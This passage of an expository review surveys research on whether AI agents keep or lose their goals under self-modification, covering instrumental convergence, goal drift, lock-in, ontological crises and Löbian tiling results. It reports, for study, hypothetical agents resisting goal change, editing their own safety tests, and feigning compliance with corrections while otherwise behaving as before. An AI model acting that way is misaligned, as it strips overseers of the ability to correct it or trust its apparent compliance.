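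Gallow therefore asks how often rational agents would choose such things. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Her utility function scores each possible world by how well it satisfies her desires, and Gallow treats this function as a random draw that meets three conditions. Each world's utility has the same expected value, is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and is independent of the other worlds' utilities. Sia picks the option with the highest expected utility. When she has n options, Gallow calls an option a convergent means, in a weak sense, if her probability of choosing it is greater than 1/n.

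In a single decision between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the options are. A preference for keeping her desires appears only when she has further choices to make. In Gallow's example, Sia must choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, but first she can either keep her present desires or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*.

Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. Half of the possible desires favour *a*, and if she has one of these, she does not mind whether she changes. The other half favour *b*, and if she has one of those, she wants to stay as she is. So none of these desires gives her a reason to change, and half give her a reason not to.

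Now suppose she may also care about whether her desires change. If she changes them, she gets a world with new desires and prize *a*. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she prefers of two other worlds, one with her old desires and *a* and one with her old desires and *b*. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If how much she likes each world is drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability is two in three, because each of the three worlds is equally likely to be her favorite and she keeps her desires in two of them. With nine prizes instead of two, it would be nine in ten.

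Sia can also face decisions in which she should change her goal. Suppose she wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it replaces her goal with that of pushing only the right button, and pushing the right button restores her original goal. She can never push the left button if she refuses to change her goal, but she can push it half the time if she lets her goal switch back and forth.

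Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list and expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions. But he does not claim to know how common those decisions are, because he sees no natural way to assign probabilities to every decision an agent might face. He also finds that Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance and options that lead to more choices later, but no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. For example, if surviving a round of Russian roulette gives her another choice, while declining to play ends the game, her tendency to favour options with more later choices can make her more likely to play.

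He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. An option can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. And even if Sia wants to protect her desires from people, people may be useful to her in other ways.

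Gallow's result does not answer the timing problem, because he assumes that Sia judges a change by her present desires, and the dispute is over whether rationality requires this. His odds are also not estimates for real systems, because he treats Sia's liking for a world with prize *a* and her old desires as unrelated to her liking for a world with prize *a* and new ones. An agent that mainly wanted the prize would like the two worlds almost equally, so it would be closer to the version of Sia who cares only about prizes and never gains by changing her desires.

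### Which claim a prediction needs

Whether a particular AI system will resist having its goal changed depends on how that system chooses. Showing that rationality requires it to keep its goal would not be enough to show that it will resist, since people often fail to do what rationality requires, and a machine might too. Nor is such a requirement necessary. If the system chooses whatever leads to the best future by its present goal, and resisting would serve that goal better than giving way, it will resist, whether or not giving way would be irrational.

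The timing problem is a stronger objection to forecasts about every possible superintelligence. If rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal, then predicting that a rational agent will keep its goal also requires knowing how it values its future, which depends on how people design and train it. Developers may well produce systems that protect their goals, because people roughly do this themselves and nobody has a well-tested way to make a very capable agent that does not. But this is a claim about what developers are likely to build, and evidence about actual systems can count for or against it.

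How certain one must be that a system will keep its goal also depends on why one is asking. A serious chance that a system will protect a bad goal is enough to justify a warning. A designer who relies on a system to keep a good goal through thousands of rewrites needs much more certainty, because a small chance of losing the goal at each rewrite adds up. If that chance is one in a thousand, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

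## How a goal can change without a decision to change it

Goal drift is a change in what a system pursues that no one, including the system, decided to make. It can happen even when the system is trying to keep its goal. One cause is a series of choices that each seem harmless at the time.

### Small errors that build up

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself if it always picks the best action by its present goal. Tětek and colleagues calculate how much an agent with small imperfections could lose. The agent might pick actions slightly worse than the best ones. Or it might always pick the action that looks best to it, but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or a discount factor that is too small.

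The loss at step t is the difference between the utility the agent could still get from that step on and the utility it will get under the policy it has by then. Discounting starts at step t for both amounts, so a loss does not look small merely because it lies far in the future. In the table, ε is the size of the error and γ is the agent's discount factor. When γ is 0.9, the most an agent can lose is 10.

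| Imperfection | What the error measures | Largest possible loss | With an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choices | Utility lost, as seen from the first step | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | Largest error in the utility of one step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | Largest error in the probability of what comes next | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 |
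| Wrong discount factor | Gap between γ and the correct factor, γ* | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | About 0.84 (γ* = 0.91) |

In the last row, k is −1/log₂ γ, the number of steps after which discounting halves the weight the agent gives a reward. When γ is 0.9, k is about 6.6.

Only the loss from poor choices grows with time. Suppose that by step t the agent's policy is bad enough to lose δ from then on. Discounted to step 1, this loss is γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's plan at step 1 was at most ε worse than the best plan, so γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it exceeds 10, so the agent may be getting nothing.

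An example like those Tětek and colleagues use shows how this could happen. A robot earns a reward of 1 for every day it waters a greenhouse, and each night it replaces itself with a new version. The versions water for 66 days and then stop for good, so the plants start to die on day 67. If each day's reward is worth 0.9 times the previous day's, then on day 1 all the reward lost after day 66 is worth only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01. The robot's plan on day 1 is therefore within 0.01 of the best one.

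A robot that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does not decline like this. It may use a little too much fertiliser every day, but its loss never rises above 0.2 because it rejects any successor that would do worse by its own standard.

Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. The limit reaches its maximum at step 918 with a discount factor of 0.99, but by step 9 with a factor of 0.5. Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its owners care that little about the distant future, they have lost only 0.01 by their own standard. But designers often discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computing, and they would still care a great deal about the greenhouse on day 67.

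This result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every imperfect agent to do so badly. They find that random errors can cause much smaller losses than the worst errors. In the environments they construct, random errors of 0.01 in the utility function cause a loss of about 0.05, and random errors of the same size in the beliefs cause a loss of about 0.11. They leave random errors of choice, which matter most here, to later work.

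The theorem also requires the agent to be nearly perfect only at the start. On day 60, the robot's plan will lose nearly 5 out of a possible 10, which is a large mistake by that version's own standard. A robot whose every version stayed within 0.01 of the best plan would never reach that point. A program that could not change itself might also contain an instruction to stop on day 67. Tětek and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the unmodified agent is nearly perfect in every situation, and it stays so because its policy never changes. A self-modifying agent, however, can hand over to a less careful successor. They suggest studying agents that know how error-prone they are, but point out that such an agent's reasoning about its errors would also contain errors.

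Finally, nobody corrects the agent in this model. Tětek and colleagues show that restoring the original policy loses at most ε in any situation where that policy is still within ε of the best, and it may gain far more. If somebody reinstalls the first version of the robot on day 67, the greenhouse gets another 66 days of water.

### Exact copies of a goal

Reinstalling the original goal requires an intact copy of it, which computers can store reliably. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue a fixed goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They do not claim that this outcome is likely.

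Suppose again that each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting a stored copy of the goal, but that the system keeps three copies and, after each rewrite, resets all three to whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

A system can protect its goal by keeping three copies and restoring them by majority vote after each rewrite. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted during a rewrite, the chance that the vote fails is about three in a million. The goal then has a 99.7% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, compared with 37% for a single copy. With five copies, the chance that a vote fails drops to about one in a hundred million.

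These figures depend on the copies failing independently. If an engineer installs the same faulty update on all three machines, they will all hold the same wrong text. Voting also increases the chance of error when each copy is more likely to be wrong than right. If p is 0.6, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

Even perfect error correction by voting protects only the stored text of a goal, not how a system interprets it. Finnveden and his co-authors consider the goal that civilisation should make its future decisions democratically. Exact copying would preserve that sentence, but it would not settle whether a million copies of one program should get a million votes. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Control Problem* objects that error-correcting codes do not carry over from one level of a system's operation to another. The objection is right about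 interpretation, because a code that repairs bits cannot detect that a system has started to use them differently.

A later edition of Finnveden and his co-authors' paper *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, accepts that storing a goal exactly does not rule out drift. If an AI system's values are spread across many habits of thought, as people's seem to be, new experiences might shift them even if nobody changes the stored goal.

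Their solution is to store the AI system that interprets the text along with the text itself. Before an important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case. Because the briefing could sway its judgment, the institution would start several copies, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer. It could also frequently reset systems doing routine work to a well-tested state. Where drift is effectively random, a vote among many systems with slightly different histories would cancel it out.

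They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. As a last resort, it could keep its systems away from anything that might change their values, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy or technology. But they admit that an institution that stopped developing technology too early might never leave Earth, and in that case would eventually perish with it.

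A reset works well against slow drift because it removes the accumulated changes. It works less well when the world has changed. A system from a thousand years ago might judge new cases as its makers intended if somebody could describe them in its own terms, but some of those terms may no longer apply to anything.

### When the goal's concepts no longer fit

A utility function usually scores states of the world as the agent understands it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when the agent adopts a better model of the world that does not contain those states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that exist according to a model. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then switches to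 quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, its goal no longer determines which states are good.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, since the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. But de Blanc points out that designers care about the world, and inputs are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. So he looks for a way to translate the old utility function into the new model.

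He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each state, the model gives the probability of each possible observation and, for each action, the probability of moving to each other state. To translate the goal, he looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. A new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another, so φ assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

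To find a good map, he also introduces a map in the other direction, here called ψ. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what an action will do from some new state. It could translate that state into the old model with φ, predict the result there and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and translated states should also lead the agent to expect the same observations. De Blanc chooses the two maps that make the following total as small as possible:

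Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here T gives the effects of action x, and A gives the observations. 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from ten random starting points and found several that no small adjustment would improve. The table shows the best one. The last column shows an added variation in which the agent's goal was to stand on the second square from the left.

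| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the result is that the agent should stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But the old utility function fits another reading equally well. In a corridor of four squares, the right end is also the square three steps from the left end. In a corridor of five, these are different squares, and on the second reading the agent stops one square short of the end. De Blanc mentions this reading and thinks it only slightly plausible. His method rules it out because it matches squares by what the agent can do and see there. That is a reasonable way to match them, but it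 was not part of the agent's goal.

The choice of map can affect what the agent does, and the old goal doesn't determine which map to use. For example, the middle square corresponds about equally well to old squares 2 and 3, so the method splits it between them. Suppose the old goal gave 1 to square 2 and 0.4 to the left end, and the agent must now wait either at the left end or in the middle. With the split, the middle is worth about 0.5, so the agent waits there. If the map sent the middle square entirely to old square 3, the middle would be worth 0 and the agent would wait at the left end.

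Ontological crises are a problem for the claim that an agent judges every change by its present goal. An agent in such a crisis has to choose how to translate its goal into its new model before the goal can rank anything in that model. It could use the old model to rank the possible translations, but it has just found that model to be wrong. So it may change its goal without ever having preferred the new one. Its stored utility function is intact, but the states that function scores no longer exist in the agent's model.

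De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for finite models and takes too much computing for large ones. He suggests that a programmer could, before switching the agent on, write the goal for one simple model and translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. This would prevent surprises later, but the programmer would still have to choose the translation method and would also have to anticipate the models.

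### Learning that moves the goal

An agent's concepts can also shift gradually. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent comes to see the world differently and so applies the same goal differently. The paper gives the example of someone who has always believed in protecting pets and starts protecting cows after deciding that they count as pets.

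Herd and colleagues argue that representation drift becomes more dangerous if programmers try to prevent motivation drift by fixing the agent's final goals in its code and never letting anything else become a goal. The programmers must define the goal precisely in advance, but the agent continues to learn after they have finished. In an example the paper takes from an earlier study by R. Pärnpuu, programmers might tell an agent to make as many diamonds as possible and define diamond by how carbon atoms bond to one another. Even this simple definition might go wrong once the agent learns about quarks.

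Human happiness is much harder to define than diamond. An agent might start by making people happy in conventional ways and seem benevolent. As it learned more, it might decide that it could achieve the same goal better by forcing heroin on people. Telling it to check first does not fully solve the problem, because the agent must also interpret an instruction such as "Check with me before you do anything I might not like".

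Herd and colleagues suggest that people cope with representation drift because they are prone to motivation drift. A Christian who helps the poor because God commands it often continues to help them after losing her faith, and finds a new justification. On their account, helping the poor became rewarding in itself through long association with her religious goals, so it no longer depends on the beliefs that led to it. An agent that worked this way would have many goals that supported one another, and a change in one concept would not overturn them all.

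This is a hypothesis about human psychology, and the process it describes would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. A person who loses her faith might also continue to despise unbelievers. Learned goals protect an agent from sudden changes in its concepts by making it less responsive to reasons for changing its goals, including good reasons.

Learned goals may also make an agent more willing to alter itself deliberately. People come to value abstract things, such as "doing rewarding new things", because these have led to pleasure in the past. An agent that learns goals this way could, by its present goals, find it attractive to rewire itself for constant pleasure. To prevent this, designers could make the agent forecast the results of each action in detail and score them against specific goals. But detailed forecasts take far more computing than quick estimates learned from past rewards.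 Herd and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent uses quick estimates to decide what to think about and detailed forecasts to decide what to do. They conclude that designers must choose between fixed goals, which the agent may come to misread, and learned goals, which may change.

### Losing the ability to learn

To apply its goal to a new situation, an agent has to learn what the situation is. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Charles Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show that edits that each raise an agent's utility can damage its ability to learn. They call this the utility–learning tension.

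In their example, a program sorts points on a line into two classes by checking whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. A polynomial of degree 1 can split the line in one place, and one of degree 9 in up to nine. With degree 9, the program can fit any labelling of ten points, so fitting ten examples is no evidence that it will get the eleventh right.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. It measures the family's capacity. Suppose the program may raise the degree of its polynomial by one whenever doing so increases its utility. A higher degree never worsens the best fit to the examples the program has already seen, and often improves it. Each edit can therefore look like progress even as the grounds for trusting the program's predictions disappear.

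Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for avoiding this. Let G be the set of all the prediction rules that the agent could come to use through the edits it would approve. The agent is certain to be able to learn from a finite number of examples, whatever their source, if and only if there is a finite number K such that

VC(G) ≤ K.

For any required accuracy and level of confidence, some number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best one in G. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that their source does not change.

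The limit on capacity has to apply to the whole of G, not just to each version of the agent. For example, the set of all polynomials has an infinite VC dimension, even though the polynomials of any fixed degree have a finite one. An auditor who approved each edit separately could therefore approve a series of edits that broke the condition.

An agent that breaks the condition loses the guarantee that it will learn, but it may still learn. Wang and his co-authors acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that an agent will break the condition makes strong assumptions, including that the agent's utility function directly rewards extra capacity and that the agent can always find another edit that adds capacity. An agent without such a reward might or might not break the condition.

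So far the agent's goal has stayed the same, and only its ability to predict has suffered. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), connects this to the correction of goals. It calls an agent teachable if people can still correct it after any series of edits it is allowed to make. Teachability depends on the agent's capacity relative to the number of corrections it receives. For example, an agent that can memorise a million separate exceptions can obey fifty corrections from its operators and behave as before everywhere else. The operators see it comply and may conclude that it has understood.

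An agent might also simplify itself until it can no longer be taught. If the concept of consent never improves its score, it may delete whatever it uses to represent consent. Later corrections about consent would then seem like noise or unrelated exceptions. Theorem 1 does not cover this danger, because removing rules can only lower the agent's capacity. The agent would still be certain to find nearly the best of its remaining rules, but none of them might involve consent. The three researchers therefore propose not only limiting capacity but also rejecting any edit that leaves the agent too hard to correct.

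The researchers tested part of this idea on a small artificial classification task. One program stopped training at a fixed limit, and another trained for more than twice as long, measured by the total size of its training steps. Their accuracy was almost the same, 0.917 and 0.915. When both received the same corrective training, accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.0050 for the program that had stopped and by 0.0044 for the other. The researchers expected a difference in this direction, but the reported spread in each figure was more than 0.003, several times the difference between them, so the experiment is very weak evidence. It also didn't test programs that choose their own edits.

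The 2025 paper proposes a safeguard with two tests. An edit must reduce the agent's errors on separate data by a set margin, and it must keep the agent within a family of rules whose capacity is limited in advance. With high probability, every edit that passes both tests reduces the agent's true error rate by at least some amount τ, which limits how many edits can pass. For example, if the error rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate is 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, at most ten edits can pass.

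An agent that can edit anything can also edit these tests, and it may have a reason to if they block changes that would raise its utility. One solution is to put the tests where the agent cannot reach them. The other is to require the agent to prove, before it changes a test, that its capacity will still be limited afterwards. Wang and his co-authors do not claim to have shown how an agent could keep providing such proofs as it rewrites the system that checks them.

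## Proving that a successor will keep the goal

A system could guard against gradual drift by changing itself only when it has proved that the change serves its present goal. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine follows this rule. Its software starts as two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other generates candidate rewrites of the software and searches for proofs that making them now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace all of the software, including the proof search.

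### What the Gödel machine needs

Expected utility here is the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life, and time spent computing counts against it. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and receives a reward of 1 per step. A rewrite that takes 50 steps to install and then raises the reward to 1.2 per step would bring in 950 × 1.2, or 1,140, instead of 1,000, so the machine should make it. With only 200 steps left, the same rewrite would bring in 180 instead of 200. If the machine leaves its software alone, it can also keep searching for a better rewrite. It therefore passes up a small gain if waiting has higher expected utility, and Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite it does make is the best one available to it.

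The designers supply the axioms from which the proofs start. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, the initial program, which events bring rewards or penalties, and what the designers know about the environment. For example, an axiom might state that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11. The machine can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it cannot make an invalid inference. But if an axiom describes the hardware incorrectly, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

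The machine may also search forever without finding a useful proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a particular rewrite is useful may be one of them. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any rewrite useful. A real machine also has limited time and memory, so it misses improvements whose proofs are too long. People adopt many changes after trying them out, without proving them useful, and some recent AI systems do the same. Schmidhuber overlooks this when he replies that people could not do much either if no proof exists.

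Another difficulty arises when the new version will also rewrite itself based on proofs. To show that this version is an improvement, the machine has to show that the rewrites the new version later proves useful will actually be useful. The machine therefore has to establish that its own axioms are reliable.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that can do basic arithmetic. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ. Gödel found a way to encode proofs as numbers, which lets T reason about its own proofs. The sentence □φ, written in T's own language, means that T has a proof of φ. Martin Löb proved the following in 1955:

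If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. Surprisingly, even a sound system cannot give this assurance about every sentence. For the sentence 1 = 2, the assurance would be "if T proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2." Since 1 is not 2, this amounts to the claim that T never proves 1 = 2, and so that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

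The general case follows from the same theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but cannot prove φ. Then we can add "φ is false" to T as an axiom without causing a contradiction, giving a larger system T*. Since T* proves both □φ → φ and that φ is false, it proves that T has no proof of φ. That amounts to a proof in T* that T* is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So T must be able to prove φ.

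### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor shows how the theorem blocks the natural plan for a safe successor. A user either offers a program some chocolate or shows it the code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designers want a program that is good, meaning that it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of accepted successors that starts from it. They plan to build a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. The problem arises when the bot is shown a copy of itself.

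1. To prove that the copy is good, T must prove that every program the copy would accept is good. So for every program Y, T must prove □good(Y) → good(Y).
2. Let Y be a program that always refuses chocolate. T can prove that Y is not good.
3. By step 1 and Löb's theorem, T also proves that Y is good.
4. T now proves a contradiction.

If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that the copy is good, so the bot rejects the copy. Yet anyone who assumes that T proves only truths can see that the copy is safe. The bot could check any particular proof the copy showed it, but it cannot prove in advance that the conclusion of every proof the copy might find is true.

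Proofs do not always lead to this kind of deadlock. Levine describes two programs in a one-off game, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let φ be the sentence "both cooperate". T can prove □φ → φ, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof of φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ, so the programs cooperate. Finding the proof makes φ true in this game, but proving that a successor is safe does not make it safe, so the agent needs some other reason to rely on the proof.

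Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle either. Andrew Critch (2019) proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Suppose T can prove, for every large enough number k, that a certain statement about k is true if the statement has a proof of length k or less. Then, once k is large enough, T can prove the statement within that length. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of the conclusion must be than the proof of the premise. Without knowing this, we cannot say how long an agent's proofs must be before the theorem affects the agent.

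### Repairs within logic

A stronger proof system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₁ be T with the extra axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, and so on down to T, but an agent that uses T cannot approve a successor that also uses T. Starting with T₁₀₀ makes the chain longer, but it still ends. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, whereas self-improvement is meant to make successors more capable.

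In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for a design that could repeat indefinitely, as tiles do across a floor. Their paper includes a repair by Benja Fallenstein called parametric polymorphism. It adds to T a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number, along with the following rule for every statement φ about that number:

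If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

The rule refers to T_κ, the enlarged system that includes the rule itself. We can show by induction on κ that this does not cause a contradiction. When κ is 0, the rule has no effect. If everything T_κ proves is true when κ is some number n, then the rule is also true when κ is n + 1, because it then yields only statements that are true for n. Everything T_κ proves is therefore true for every whole number κ.

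An agent that uses T_κ acts once it has proved that its action keeps things safe for κ more steps. Its successor has the same axioms and follows the same rule. Because the successor acts only on such proofs, the agent can infer κ − 1 safe steps after the handover, and the handover itself brings the total to κ. The agent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, and the copy can approve another. The proof system no longer gets weaker, but the agent has to state its goal as a condition that holds at each step, and it can act only on what it can prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the puzzle only partly solved and left open how a self-modifying agent that works with probabilities should decide.

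Payor repairs his chocolate bot by changing what it has to prove about a successor. Under the new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only when there is a proof in T that the successor is good in the same sense. The bot requires such a proof before accepting any successor, so it meets the definition automatically and accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts every successor that the earlier bot would have accepted.

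However, the bot knows only that proofs of safety will exist. To conclude that its successors will take the chocolate, it would have to assume that T proves nothing false, which it still cannot establish. Payor notes in *Working through a small tiling result* that somebody proposed this repair 13 years earlier, and calls it brittle. For example, the new bot rejects a program that accepts successors once it proves that a proof of their safety exists, although this program would also be safe if T proves only truths.

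### Successors that are more intelligent

An agent that builds a more intelligent successor cannot approve it by checking each thing it will do, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that people could not foresee what much greater minds would do.

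Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that any solution base the agent's trust in its successor on general facts about how the successor chooses, not on a list of its choices. This condition rules out easy answers, such as writing out the successor's response to every situation in advance. But it does not supply a method, and the agent cannot prove the most obvious general fact, that the successor acts only on sound proofs.

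An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose its goal is that somebody should press a button at some point, with no deadline. The agent sees that tomorrow's version of itself will have the same goal, concludes that the button will get pressed, and leaves it alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that could vouch for all its successors without limit would be vulnerable to it, so a repair has to let the agent trust a successor enough to approve it without letting the agent put off its goal forever.

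### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent could also give up certainty and reason with probabilities. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (recounted in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). But a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities faces a paradox. Let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 0.5". If the system knows that it gives G a probability of 0.4, it should be certain that G is true, and if it knows that it gives G a probability of 0.6, it should be certain that G is false.

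Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, avoid the paradox by letting the system know its own probabilities to any finite precision but not exactly. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b, their principle is:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system can give G a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower limits around 0.5, but it is unsure whether the probability is slightly below 0.5. Probabilities of this kind have been proved to exist for every sentence at once, including sentences about the probabilities themselves. The proof does not show how to calculate them, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. Knowing its present probabilities is also not enough for a system to show that a later version's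 probabilities will be accurate.

Logical induction, which gives unproved statements prices that serve as probabilities, comes closer to this kind of trust. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proved that a logical inductor comes to defer to its later prices. Suppose that on day 1,000 it considers a statement that it expects to have thought about much more by day 2,000. If it assumes that the price on day 2,000 will be 0.8, it will give the statement a probability of about 0.8 on that assumption, without needing to know how its later self will reach that price. This is a form of trust in a better-informed successor. A program can in principle do the calculation, but far too slowly to be practical.

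The guarantee holds only in the long run. Early prices can be almost anything, and no one can say in advance when they will become reliable. Payor notes in a comment on his post that the theory guarantees only that the total disturbance an adversary can cause is finite. That is a weak assurance for an agent choosing a successor, because a single bad choice may be irreversible. The result also covers only beliefs, so an agent may trust its successor's beliefs and still want to change how the successor acts on them.

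### When an agent would leave its successor alone

Demski and colleagues therefore define an agent as trusting a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. A design tiles, with respect to a stated set of possible modifications, if its earlier versions trust its later ones in this sense. Tiling does not make the later versions safe for anybody else, since an agent with a harmful goal can also trust its successor.

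An agent may fail to trust its later self even when both have the same utility function. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that takes the result into account will refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

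Updateless decision theory, introduced by Wei Dai in 2009, removes this conflict. An agent that follows it does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Demski and colleagues can easily prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same result by choosing a policy that acts as the modified agent would from the start. They assume that the world responds only to the agent's behaviour, not to how it thinks. But such an agent has already worked out everything its later self will do, so it has not had to trust that later self.

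A more realistic agent works out each choice when it comes up, and the resulting choices may not be the best combination. Suppose somebody asks an agent twice to press a green or a red button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red now, although pressing green twice would pay more. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself so that it presses green.

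Demski and colleagues prove that when no such coordination failures arise, the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modification. The agent doesn't know which action its later self will take, but it knows that its later self will choose the best action by the same decision rule. A self-modification would instead force one particular action. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent expects at least as much value from letting its later self choose, so it expects to gain nothing by modifying itself.

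These assumptions are strong. Each edit may change the agent's response to only one observation and must not lead to further edits. The agent must also correctly predict or overestimate the value of its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The later *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this condition. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that an error in the forecast carries over to the final result without growing, so an agent whose forecast is off by 0.01 might prefer an edit by up to 0.01. To remove this preference completely, the agent would have to learn until its error was zero for every edit it could make.

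Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences. They would like to replace the assumption of foresight with logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs are arbitrary, so they are a poor basis for deciding what the agent would have wanted to commit to. They suggest extra conditions that might solve this and conjecture that a better theorem would follow, though they say it would still be "woefully unrealistic".

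### Checking any program, and building one to be checked

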